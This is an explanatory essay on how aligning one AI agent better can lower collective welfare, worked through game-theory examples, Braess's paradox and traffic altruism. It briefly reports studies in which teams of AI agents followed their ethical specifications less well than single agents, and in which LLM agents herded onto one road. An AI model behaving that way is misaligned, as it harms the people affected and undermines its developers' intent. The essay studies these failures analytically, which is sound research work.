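# When making one AI agent better aligned makes the collective outcome worse

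## What it means for one agent's improvement to make things worse

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Developers mostly align one system at a time. They change a model's training or instructions, then check whether it behaves more as they intended. The model then acts among people and other AI systems, and the outcome depends on all of them. So even if one agent's objective improves and every other agent's objective stays the same, the people affected can end up worse off in total. A change with this result is a *welfare reversal*.

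Traffic researchers know a version of this effect well. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that when some drivers choose routes to spare others delay, a road network can end up more congested than if everyone were selfish. The effect can also occur outside traffic, with as few as two agents who have two options each.

### Two agents and a shared supply

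Agent 1 controls a supply that agent 2 draws on, such as computing time on a shared machine. Agent 1 can ration the supply or give it freely, and agent 2 can use it moderately or heavily. They choose at the same time, and each acts for a different person. Each cell below shows the payoff to agent 1's person, then the payoff to agent 2's person.

| | Agent 2 uses moderately | Agent 2 uses heavily |
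|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 rations** | 4, 4 (total 8) | 0, 3 (total 3) |
| **Agent 1 gives freely** | 3, 6 (total 9) | −1, 7 (total 6) |

An agent's *objective* assigns a number to each possible outcome, which the agent tries to maximise. Suppose both agents start out selfish, so agent 1 maximises the first number and agent 2 the second.

A *best response* is the choice that scores highest on an agent's own objective, given what the others do. Agent 1's best response is always to ration, which gives it 4 rather than 3 if agent 2's use is moderate, and 0 rather than −1 if it is heavy. Agent 2's best response is moderate use if agent 1 rations (4 rather than 3) and heavy use if the supply is free (7 rather than 6). So agent 1 rations, agent 2 uses moderately, and neither can gain by switching alone. This pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, or just an *equilibrium*, meaning that each agent's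 choice is a best response to the others'. *Welfare* measures how well everyone does. If we take it to be the sum of the payoffs, welfare at this equilibrium is 8.

Now suppose agent 1 gets a better objective, which is to maximise the total rather than only its own person's payoff, while agent 2 stays selfish. Agent 1 now gives freely whatever agent 2 does, because giving freely produces the higher total in both cases (9 rather than 8, and 6 rather than 3). Agent 2's best response to a free supply is heavy use, so the new equilibrium is give/heavy and the total drops from 8 to 6.

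Changing agent 2 as well reverses the loss. If both agents maximise the total, agent 1 gives freely, agent 2 uses moderately, and the total is 9, the highest in the table. Changing only agent 2 leaves the total at 8, because agent 1 still rations and agent 2 already used moderately.

| Who maximises the total | Equilibrium | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | ration / moderate | 4, 4 | 8 |
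| Agent 1 only | give / heavy | −1, 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 only | ration / moderate | 4, 4 | 8 |
| Both agents | give / moderate | 3, 6 | 9 |

The total falls by 2 points because agent 1's new objective accounts for one *externality* while agent 2 still ignores another. An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that its own objective leaves out. When agent 2 is moderate and agent 1 gives freely, agent 1's person loses 1 point and the other person gains 2. A selfish agent 1 ignores that gain, but the new objective counts it. If agent 2 had stayed moderate, the total would have risen from 8 to 9. But heavy use has an externality too, since it makes agent 1's person lose 4 points under either supply policy, and agent 2 still ignores that loss. Once the supply is free, agent 2 switches to heavy use because its own person gains 1 point, and the total falls from 9 to 6. Rationing had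 prevented this, though no one intended it to, by making heavy use unprofitable.

It's tempting to conclude that agent 1 has simply blundered, and that a cleverer welfare-maximiser would have gone on rationing. In this game that's wrong. Against a heavy user, giving freely still yields 6 and rationing only 3, so agent 1 is choosing correctly given what agent 2 does. (An agent that could fix its choice in advance, and let agent 2 see it, would indeed ration.)

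Economists and computer scientists commonly measure how bad an equilibrium is by the *price of anarchy*. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed this measure for costs, as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For payoffs, it is the best possible payoff divided by the payoff in the worst equilibrium. The selfish version of the supply game has a price of anarchy of 9/8, or 1.125, which rises to 9/6, or 1.5, after agent 1's improvement. Neither figure alone describes the reversal, because each compares an equilibrium with the best possible outcome, whereas a reversal is a comparison between the equilibria before and after the change.

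### Better by whose standard?

Agent 1's new objective was better in the sense that it took everyone into account. Someone who deploys an AI system often uses "better" to mean that the system does more of what *they* want. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) define *direct alignment* as a system pursuing goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it imposes externalities on other people. They define *social alignment* as a system pursuing goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Plainer names are *alignment with the user* and *alignment with welfare*, where "the user" can be any *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for.

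One of their examples is a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network and increases political polarisation along the way. Its operator finds out and carries on. The system is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is entirely a social one. Externalities make all the difference on the account in *Aligned with Whom?*: if the operator were a perfect altruist, who weighed other people's welfare exactly as much as their own, then a system aligned with the operator would be aligned with society too. (That assumes the altruist is right about what society wants.)

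People use "alignment" for several targets. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, use it for a system that is trying to behave as some human intends, and they pick the developer as that human, not the user. The target in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company's Claude models should behave, lies somewhere between the user's payoff and the total payoff. It distinguishes the principals Claude acts for from other people whose interests should still carry weight. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests.

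The distinction matters because alignment with the user can also cause a reversal. The *prisoner's dilemma* is the simplest example. Two agents, each acting for a different person, choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each person gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its person gets 4 and the other person gets 0. A selfish agent does best by defecting whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

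Suppose agent 2 is selfish and defects, while agent 1 cooperates no matter what, perhaps because its developer trained it on the wrong objective. Agent 1 is badly misaligned with its user, who gets 0 while the other person gets 4. The developer then fixes agent 1 so that it maximises its user's payoff. It now defects, and both people get 1. The user has gained 1, the other person has lost 3, and the total has fallen from 4 to 2.

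Nobody has been foolish here. The user was right to want the fix, and the developer delivered exactly what the user asked for.

Neither aligning an agent with its user nor aligning it with total welfare is safe in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing agent 1 from selfish to maximising total welfare raises the total from 2 to 4, and doing the same to agent 2 raises it to 6. In the supply game, aligning agent 1 with its user helps instead, because changing it from giving freely to serving only its own user raises the total from 6 back to 8.

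### The exact statement

A precise definition has to separate what an agent maximises from what happens to its principal, the person it acts for. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) does this with two games. The agents choose the actions in both, but one game scores the outcomes by the agents' objectives and the other scores the same outcomes by the principals' payoffs.

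Using that idea, let $v_i(s)$ be the payoff to person $i$ when the agents' choices are $s$, and let welfare be $W(s)=\sum_i v_i(s)$. Let $u_i$ be the objective that agent $i$ maximises, which may or may not equal $v_i$. The agents start at an equilibrium $s$ for the objectives $(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n)$. Someone then replaces $u_1$ with a new objective $u_1'$ that is closer to its target. The target is $v_1$ for alignment with the user and $W$ for alignment with welfare. The available actions, the payoffs $v_i$ and all the other objectives stay as they were. The agents adjust and arrive at an equilibrium $s'$ for the new objectives. The change is a welfare reversal if

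$$W(s') < W(s).$$

Calling a new objective "closer" to the target requires a way to measure the distance between objectives, unless the new objective equals the target, as in both examples above.

$W$ adds up the payoffs to people, which don't change when an agent's objective does. If we added up the agents' objectives instead, the harmful change in the supply game would look like an improvement. With agent 1 maximising the total, ration/moderate scores 8 on agent 1's objective and 4 on agent 2's, for a sum of 12, while give/heavy scores 6 and 7, for a sum of 13. Give/heavy scores higher only because this sum counts agent 2's person twice.

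We also have to fix the alignment target before looking at the outcome. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from bad results because almost any harm can be called unintended afterwards, which makes "misaligned" a label for failure in general. Suppose taking part in a bad outcome were enough to make an agent misaligned. If a change to an agent then led to a bad outcome, we would say the agent hadn't really improved, and it would be true by definition that better alignment never causes such an outcome.

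The choice of welfare measure also matters. Summing payoffs, the utilitarian measure, assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's. A common alternative, which economists name after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the payoff of whoever is worst off. If agent 1 maximised the lower of the two payoffs in the supply game, it would keep rationing and the outcome would not change, because rationing makes the lower payoff 4 rather than 3 against a moderate user and 0 rather than −1 against a heavy one. The reversal in that game therefore depends on summing payoffs, though other payoffs would produce a reversal under the Rawlsian measure.

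Then there is the problem of games with more than one equilibrium, and the supply game turns into one if agent 1 improves only part of the way. Let agent 1 maximise its own person's payoff plus $\lambda$ times the payoff to agent 2's person, so that $\lambda=0$ is selfish and $\lambda=1$ is the total. Against a moderate user, giving freely beats rationing when $3+6\lambda > 4+4\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda$ is above 1/2. Against a heavy user it does so when $-1+7\lambda > 3\lambda$, which only needs $\lambda$ above 1/4. This splits the range in three:

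- Below 1/4, agent 1 always rations and the total stays at 8.
- Between 1/4 and 1/2, ration/moderate and give/heavy are both equilibria. The total may be 8 or 6, and the objectives alone don't settle which.
- Above 1/2, only give/heavy is left, and the total is 6.

In the middle range, whether welfare falls depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. A strict test counts a change as a reversal only if *every* equilibrium after it is worse than *every* equilibrium before it. The full change from $\lambda=0$ to $\lambda=1$ passes that test, since there is a single equilibrium at each end. Another test compares worst cases. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) does this for traffic with the *perversity index*, which is the worst-case congestion cost when some of the traffic is altruistic, relative to the cost if all of it were selfish.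 An index above 1 means that altruism can do harm. Unlike the price of anarchy, the index compares outcomes before and after the change, as a claim of reversal requires.

All of this assumes that the agents settle into an equilibrium, which they sometimes won't. Roughgarden (2015) likewise notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the participants reach an equilibrium.

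### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

Many writers on AI safety argue, correctly, that well-aligned agents can produce a bad outcome together, though this claim is weaker than it may sound. Sourbut and colleagues illustrate it with two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beachfront is worth 2 alone and 0 if shared. If these numbers also reflect what the passengers care about, both cars are perfectly aligned with their users, yet both take the motorway, for a total of 6. Splitting up would have given 8. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that there are games with two agents and two actions each in which both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and pursue them perfectly, but the welfare lost at the only equilibrium is almost the entire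 gap between the best and worst conceivable welfare.

Results like these show that aligning each agent with its user isn't enough, but they don't show that it made anything worse, because they don't include the outcome before the agents were aligned. The car example would be a reversal if the car started with a faulty objective that sent it along the beachfront. Repairing the objective would then lower the total from 8 to 6.

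Most of the recent evidence on language models supports the weaker claim. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams were better at reaching business goals but followed their ethical specifications less well. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". Großmann cautions that this study and three similar ones do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Testing for a reversal would also require comparing the same team before and after one member improved. Experiments that vary how many members of a group are aligned come closer to this, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that a larger share of aligned agents made group behaviour worse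 in Japanese and better in English.

The other claim concerns a single agent whose objective is only partly right. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only the first two into the objective. As the system optimises, the designer's overall utility rises for a while and then falls, because the system keeps taking resources away from diversity and well-being. Under stated conditions, optimising any fixed objective with such gaps eventually makes the designer worse off without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related result for very capable agents. A fixed objective that scores outcomes but carries too little information about what the designer wants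 tends to lead to catastrophe in settings where random or simple behaviour would have been harmless.

These problems are serious, but they involve no other agents, and the harm in these models comes from flaws in the objective. If a lone agent is given the true welfare function, welfare can't fall, because the agent picks the best of the same options it had before. In the supply game, welfare falls even though agent 1 has the complete, true welfare function.

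Part of the lone-agent argument still applies when there are several agents. Suppose agent 1 now maximises welfare exactly. At the new equilibrium, its choice is at least as good for welfare as its old choice would be, given what the others are now doing. So if welfare has fallen, the others must have changed their behaviour in a way that would have lowered welfare even if agent 1 had not changed its own. In the supply game, for example, heavy use under the old rationing would have lowered the total from 8 to 3. The same does not hold for alignment with the user. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2 defects both before and after the fix, so the whole loss comes from agent 1's own switch.

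The next sections examine three sources of reversal. First, two errors may have been cancelling each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperating agent was making a mistake by its user's standard, but that mistake offset part of the harm that agent 2's selfishness would otherwise do. Second, the other agents may respond to the change, as agent 2 did when the supply became free. Third, the agents may still be learning, so changing one alters the experience the others learn from, and it can be hard to work out from their objectives where they will all end up.

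## Braess's paradox: how a new road can slow every driver

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which opening a new road makes every driver's journey take longer. The new road is fast and free, and each driver who takes it has good reason to. The network is probably the best-known example of a local improvement that leaves everyone worse off, and it's small enough to work through by hand.

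### The network, step by step

Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, gives the version with the simplest numbers. One unit of traffic travels from a start to a finish. It consists of so many drivers that no single one makes a noticeable difference to congestion. There are two routes:

- The northern route begins with a narrow road to town V, which takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of all drivers on it. A wide road then leads from V to the finish and takes 1 hour however many people use it.
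- The southern route has the same roads in the opposite order: a wide one to town W (1 hour), then a narrow one to the finish ($x$ hours).

The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours. If more than half went north, the southern route would be quicker and some would move back. Traffic researchers call this even split a *Wardrop equilibrium* because all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route is quicker. It is a Nash equilibrium for a large number of players who each have a negligible effect on travel times.

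Now someone opens a link from V to W that takes no time to cross. For a northern driver arriving at V, the link and the second narrow road are faster than the wide road, taking half an hour at current traffic instead of an hour. For a southern driver at the start, reaching W by way of V and the link is also faster, taking half an hour instead of an hour on the wide road.

Let $y$ be the share of drivers who have switched to the new route, with the rest still split evenly between the two old routes. Each narrow road then carries $(1+y)/2$ of the traffic, so a trip takes $1+y$ hours by the new route and $(3+y)/2$ hours by either old route. The average trip takes $3/2 + y^2/2$ hours.

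| Share using the link | New route | Old routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.53 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Until everyone has switched, the new route is quicker than the old ones, so switching is rational. Once half the drivers have switched, their trip takes 1.5 hours, the same as before the link existed. But the other drivers now need 1.75 hours, so they switch too. The switching stops only when everyone is on the new route, which then takes 2 hours.

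No driver can save time by switching routes alone. Both narrow roads now take a full hour, so a driver who returns to the old northern route still spends 1 + 1 = 2 hours. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the link, their trips would take 1.5 hours again, but then each of them could save half an hour by breaking the agreement.

The cause is an externality. A driver on an old route adds traffic to one narrow road, while a driver on the new route adds traffic to both. The first driver to switch saves half an hour and delays other drivers by half an hour in total. Every later switch delays other drivers by more in total than it saves the person switching. The best possible average is 1.5 hours with or without the link, so the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 2/1.5, or 4/3.

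The link's effect also depends on the amount of traffic. With $Q$ units of traffic instead of one, the same calculation shows that the link helps when $Q$ is below 2/3, does harm when $Q$ is between 2/3 and 2, and makes no difference above 2, because nobody uses it. Goncalves Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, credit Pas and Principio (1997) with finding that, for fixed delay functions, the paradox occurs only at intermediate levels of demand.

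### How bad it gets, and how often

Roughgarden proves that if every road's delay has the form $ax+b$, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however large the network. It follows that closing roads can cut travel times by at most a quarter, because closures can't beat the best possible routing on the full network, and the average travel time under that routing is at least three quarters of the average at equilibrium. Braess's small network reaches this limit, with travel time falling from 2 hours to 1.5. If delays can rise more steeply, there is no general limit. For every $n$, some network with $n$ junctions gets faster by a factor of $n/2$ when $n/2-1$ of its roads close. Unless P = NP, there is also no efficient general method for detecting the paradox.

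Theoretical results on how often the paradox occurs look contradictory. *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012) cites a result by Steinberg and Zangwill that, under reasonable assumptions, the paradox is about as likely to occur as not. In 2006 Valiant and Roughgarden showed that, in a natural model of random networks, a large enough network almost certainly has some set of roads whose closure would reduce travel times by a constant factor at some amount of traffic. That result doesn't establish whether the next road a city builds will do harm at the traffic the city actually has.

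Goncalves Moreira and Zverovich keep Braess's four junctions but grade the roads from motorways to local streets, as in real networks. This makes the paradox rare. In one of their settings, each step down in grade adds 10% to the travel time on an empty road, and the five roads get random grades from 1 to 10. The chance that the paradox is possible at any level of traffic is then at most 1.13%.

Evidence from real streets is thin, considering how often people repeat it. The oldest case is Stuttgart, where, by Murchland's 1970 account, large investments in city-centre roads failed to bring the expected improvement until a cross-street closed. New York's case goes back to a December 1990 newspaper article, "What if They Closed 42d Street and Nobody Noticed?", which UMass' web page *The Braess Paradox* lists. *TraSculptor* (2025), a paper on road-planning software, adds Seoul and refers readers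 to Wikipedia for all three cities. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) includes Boston among the cities where researchers have observed the paradox.

The detailed result for Boston comes from a simulation. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the city's main roads as 246 one-way links and sent 10,000 vehicles an hour from Harvard Square to Boston Common. At equilibrium, drivers spent about 30% more time than necessary. Closing any one of six links shortened the average trip, while closing most of the others lengthened it. Similar simulations found seven such links out of 217 in London and twelve out of 319 in New York. These figures assume a single origin and destination, a fixed number of trips and a standard formula for delays. Youn and colleagues note that other start and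 end points could change which roads slow traffic.

If traffic improves after a real street closes, the paradox may not be the reason. It requires drivers to change routes, but some of them may have taken the train instead. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) points out another difficulty, which is that the paradox is by definition a comparison of equilibria, and real traffic may never reach one. Better information doesn't seem to remove the effect, at least in simulation. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) found that it can still occur when drivers rely on their own experience or on data like that from a navigation app.

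### Language-model agents on Braess's roads

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the experimenter fixes the number of trips and can run the same network with and without the link. Rapoport and colleagues did this with groups of 18 people in 2009. Goodyear, Guo and Johari repeated the experiment with 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025).

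The agents chose routes for 40 rounds. A narrow road cost each agent on it 10 points times the number of agents using it, and a wide road cost a flat 210. Without the link, the equilibrium is nine agents on each route, at a cost of 300 each. With the link, the route that uses both narrow roads is the cheapest whatever the other agents do, because a narrow road costs at most 180. All 18 agents should then take that route, at a cost of 360 each.

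A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt includes a record of them, and Goodyear and colleagues tested eight combinations of what the prompt contained. The agents saw either a full transcript of the game so far, including their own earlier reasoning, or a short summary. They also saw either their payoffs or their *regret*, meaning how much more they would have earned with the best choice in that round, and either everyone's routes or only their own. The costs in the table below are estimates from the reported route counts, treating the reported spread as variation between rounds.

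| What each agent saw | Agents on the link route (of 18) | Cost without link | Cost with link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: own route, regret | 17.7 | 306 | 358 |
| Summary: all routes, regret | 17.4 | 310 | 356 |
| Summary: own route, payoff | 15.9 | 306 | 347 |
| Summary: all routes, payoff | 10.9 | 314 | 319 |
| Transcript: own route, regret | 17.5 | 371 | 353 |
| Transcript: all routes, regret | 9.9 | 350 | 329 |
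| Transcript: own route, payoff | 8.3 | 358 | 325 |
| Transcript: all routes, payoff | 4.7 | 359 | 349 |

The paradox appeared in all four versions with summaries, though only barely in one. Rapoport's human subjects were in the same range, with an average of 14.8 of 18 taking the link route.

With full transcripts, the link made things better because the agents had done so badly without it, not because they were wise enough to avoid it. Without the link, they crowded onto the same road, and only about 15% took the quieter one, compared with 50% in an even split. Their costs were already close to the 360 of the bad equilibrium, so the link could not make them much worse. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with transcripts often reacted only to the previous round. Herding can also make a link's effect hard to predict in theory. In the model in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*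 (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), many drivers simply follow the majority, and an extra link can help if someone is able to steer the herd but may do harm otherwise.

One comparison in the table bears directly on alignment. When agents with summaries of everyone's routes see regret instead of payoffs, they get better at choosing what is best for themselves, but with the link open their average cost rises from about 319 to 356. Without the link, it hardly changes. The switch to regret improved all 18 agents at once, so it doesn't test the effect of improving just one, but it does show that better individual decisions can leave the same individuals worse off.

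Models newer than GPT-4o don't always spread out more sensibly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads, where an even split takes 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the experimenters added one sentence warning that many other drivers would probably see the message and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Groups of people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split.

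This isn't Braess's paradox, because there was no new road and the agents weren't in equilibrium. Any one of them could have saved about 69 minutes by switching. The same model didn't lock in completely with its reasoning mode on.

### Telling some drivers about more roads

Information can also do harm even when everyone responds to it perfectly. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study drivers who know about different roads, as users of different navigation apps might. The paradox occurs when one group learns about more of the existing roads and its own travel time goes up.

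In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or go through a midpoint, with a choice of two roads on each half of the way. Call them A and B for the first half, C and D for the second. If $x$ is the traffic on a road, the costs are:

- Direct road: $x$
- Road A: $x/2$
- Road B: $x+3/4$
- Road C: $4x/3$
- Road D: 2, whatever the traffic

A large group of 3.25 units knows the direct road, B, and C. A small group of 1 unit knows the direct road, A, and D. At equilibrium, the small group takes A and D, with a travel time of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. In the large group, 0.75 units take B and C, with a travel time of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the other 2.5 units take the direct road, which also has a travel time of 2.5.

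Then the large group learns about road A. Road A takes 0.5 and road B takes 1.5, so drivers from the large group switch to A. As A fills up, the small group moves to the direct road. In the new equilibrium, 1.5 units of the large group take A and C, with a travel time of 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. The remaining 1.75 units join the small group on the direct road, which now carries 2.75 units and also takes 2.75. Every driver's trip takes 10% longer than before, including those of the drivers who learned about road A.

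Whether any of this can happen depends on the layout of the roads. A network is *series-parallel* if it can be built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Milchtaich showed in 2006 that such networks are immune to the classic paradox. The network in this example is series-parallel, so informational harm can occur where the classic paradox can't. Few real networks have a layout that rules out informational harm for all possible travel-time functions. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this requires a stricter layout than series-parallel, a chain of blocks in which every route through a block has at least one road to itself.

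When some drivers don't know all the roads, the worst-case price of anarchy is no higher than when everyone does. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) shows that the paradox cannot occur in ring-shaped networks, or in any network under a different measure of performance.

### Adding an option is not changing an objective

In Braess's paradox, a new road gives drivers another option without changing their objectives. A welfare reversal instead starts with a change to one agent's objective, while the available options stay the same. In the supply game, agent 2 could choose heavy use from the start, but it became worth choosing only after agent 1's objective changed.

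Braess's paradox and the alignment case follow the same sequence. Someone makes a change that would help, or at least do no harm, if everyone else carried on as before. The others then change their behavior in response, and total welfare falls. Neither can happen to an agent acting alone, because an extra road can't slow a driver who has the whole network to himself, and a lone agent with the true welfare function can't lower welfare.

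Braess's paradox applies directly to alignment with the user. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a new road as a cut in that road's travel time, from infinity to the real figure. So suppose the link has always been open, but every driver's navigation agent wrongly assigns it an infinite travel time, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. Developers now correct the agents one at a time, so that each minimises its own user's actual travel time. The corrections change the agents' objectives but not the available routes, and the first table in this section applies with $y$ as the share of corrected agents. Each correction gives its user a quicker trip than the uncorrected agent would have. Every correction after the first also raises the average travel time, and once all the agents are corrected, every trip takes 2 hours. Corrections that every user would want have therefore produced a welfare reversal.

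Valiant and Roughgarden's theorem about how common harmful roads are doesn't show how often changing an agent's objective does harm, though. Another difference is that every driver in Braess's network loses the same half hour, so the result doesn't depend on how one adds up welfare, unlike the result in the supply game.

In Braess's network, aligning every driver with collective welfare would improve the outcome. If they all minimised total travel time, the link would stay empty and trips would take 1.5 hours, because such drivers can always ignore a road that doesn't help. Michael Gastner, one of the researchers behind the Boston simulation, says in Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* that "selfish drivers optimize a wrong function". On that view, the solution is to give drivers the right function, but this assumes that all of them get it. If only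 some are altruistic, total travel time can rise or fall depending on the network.

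## Altruistic drivers among selfish ones

Traffic can be slower when only some drivers are altruistic than when all are selfish. Researchers have proved how much slower it can get and found conditions under which this slowdown cannot happen. In these models, the altruists aim to maximize total welfare itself.

### What an altruistic driver minimises

A selfish driver minimises their own travel time. An altruistic driver also counts the delay they add to everyone else's trip. Suppose a road carrying traffic $x$ takes $\ell(x)$ hours. One more driver spends $\ell(x)$ hours on it and slows down everyone already there by a tiny amount. Those tiny amounts add up to $x\,\ell'(x)$, where $\ell'(x)$ is the rate at which the delay grows with traffic. So an altruist treats the cost of the road as

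$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x),$$

which economists call its *marginal cost*. A road that takes $2x$ hours has a marginal cost of $2x + 2x = 4x$, twice its travel time. If a road takes the same time however full it is, its marginal cost is just its travel time.

When all drivers are altruistic and each is negligibly small, the equilibrium minimizes total travel time on any network. Total travel time is the sum of $x\,\ell(x)$ over all roads, and a road's marginal cost is the rate at which that total rises as traffic on that road increases. At equilibrium, no altruist can find a route with a lower marginal cost, so no small shift of traffic would reduce the total. These models assume that delays grow at a steady or increasing rate, which makes the total convex, so no larger shift would reduce it either.

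This argument needs every driver to be an altruist. Selfish drivers don't choose by marginal cost, so they can undo what the altruists do.

### Three roads, cars and vans

Brown uses an example with only three parallel roads to prove that the harm can be large. Half the traffic is cars and half is vans, and a low bridge keeps the vans off road A.

- Road A takes 1 hour, whatever the traffic.
- Road B takes $2x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of all traffic on it.
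- Road C takes a hair under 2 hours, whatever the traffic.

If everyone is selfish, the vans take B. They make up half the traffic, so B takes 1 hour, which is much better than C. The cars take A, because B would take more than an hour if any of them joined it. Every trip takes 1 hour.

Now the vans become altruistic. B's marginal cost is $4x$, or 2 hours at current traffic, and C's is slightly less. A van that moves to C spends almost an hour longer on the road but saves the other vans on B slightly more than that in total, so vans start to leave. As soon as B gets a little faster than A, cars move over from A. This brings B's travel time back to 1 hour and its marginal cost back to 2 hours, so the remaining vans leave as well. In the end, all the cars are on B, all the vans are on C, and A is empty.

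| Who is altruistic | Cars use | Vans use | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A (1 hour) | B (1 hour) | 1 hour |
| Vans only | B (1 hour) | C (2 hours) | 1.5 hours |
| Cars only | A (1 hour) | B (1 hour) | 1 hour |
| Everyone | A (1 hour) | B (1 hour) | 1 hour |

(The table rounds C up to 2 hours and leaves out the few vans that use C when everyone is altruistic.)

The vans lose an hour each and the cars gain nothing. The equilibrium is unique both before and after the change, so this is a welfare reversal by the strict test. If the vans become altruistic one at a time, each moves to C, a car takes its place on B, and the average trip time rises by the same amount, starting with the first van. If the cars then become altruistic too, they return to A one by one, and each makes room on B for a van. The average trip time therefore rises steadily until half the traffic is altruistic,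 then falls steadily back to 1 hour.

Each van here decides for itself, unlike a fleet under a single controller, which could foresee that the cars would react.

### How much harm partial altruism can do

The perversity index compares this kind of outcome with the one that selfish drivers would produce. For the three roads it is 1.5. Brown calculates the highest value it can reach on any series-parallel network, given how steeply delays rise. If the delays are polynomials of degree at most $p$ (so $p=1$ means straight lines) and a share $s$ of the traffic is selfish, the index is at most

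$$1 + p \times \min(s,\, 1-s).$$

This peaks at $1 + p/2$ when the traffic is half selfish and half altruistic, and falls to 1 as either group disappears. Three roads are enough to reach the limit for every $p$ and every $s$.

The example of the cars and vans shows where the formula comes from. On a road of degree $p$, marginal cost can be up to $p+1$ times the travel time, so an altruist may give up a 1-hour road for one that takes $p+1$ hours. If selfish drivers fill the gap, the altruist loses $p$ hours without helping anyone. If half the traffic does this, the average travel time rises from 1 hour to $1+p/2$ hours.

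The title of Brown's paper says partial altruism is worse than complete selfishness, which is true of the worst cases. With linear delays, all-selfish traffic is never more than 4/3 as slow as the best possible routing. Partly altruistic traffic can be 1.5 times as slow as *selfish* traffic, and therefore at least 1.5 times as slow as the best routing. The table gives both limits for steeper delays, calculated from Brown's formulas.

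| Degree $p$ | Worst case, half altruistic (relative to selfish) | Worst case, all selfish (relative to best) | Selfish shares for which partial altruism has the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 31% to 69% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.90 | 30% to 70% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.15 | 29% to 71% |

As $p$ grows, the range in the last column slowly widens to include every mixture. If delays can be arbitrarily steep, altruistic traffic with even a very small share of selfish drivers can do worse, in the worst case, than entirely selfish traffic.

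I would be wary of treating these limits as forecasts, because they depend on the low bridge or something like it. All the examples that reach them keep the altruists off a road that the selfish drivers can use. If we raise the bridge, the altruistic vans take A, the cars take B, and every trip takes 1 hour, just as it would if everyone were selfish. Converting more drivers then helps, and the average falls to 0.875 hours once three quarters of the traffic is altruistic.

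*Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) analyzes a similar case with two roads open to everyone. One takes 1 hour and the other takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using it. Routing is optimal when at most half the drivers are selfish. When the selfish fraction $s$ is larger, the ratio of average travel time to the optimum is $\frac{4}{3}(1-s+s^2)$. Average travel time is about 8% above the optimum when three quarters of the drivers are selfish, and a third above it when they all are.

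### When more altruists always help

Hill and Brown give conditions under which adding altruists can never increase total travel time, however few there are. The network must be series-parallel, and two things must be true of the routes:

- **Equal access.** Altruistic and selfish drivers can use the same routes.
- **Free combination.** Drivers can use every route that the roads make physically possible. Hill and Brown call such a network "Braess-resistant".

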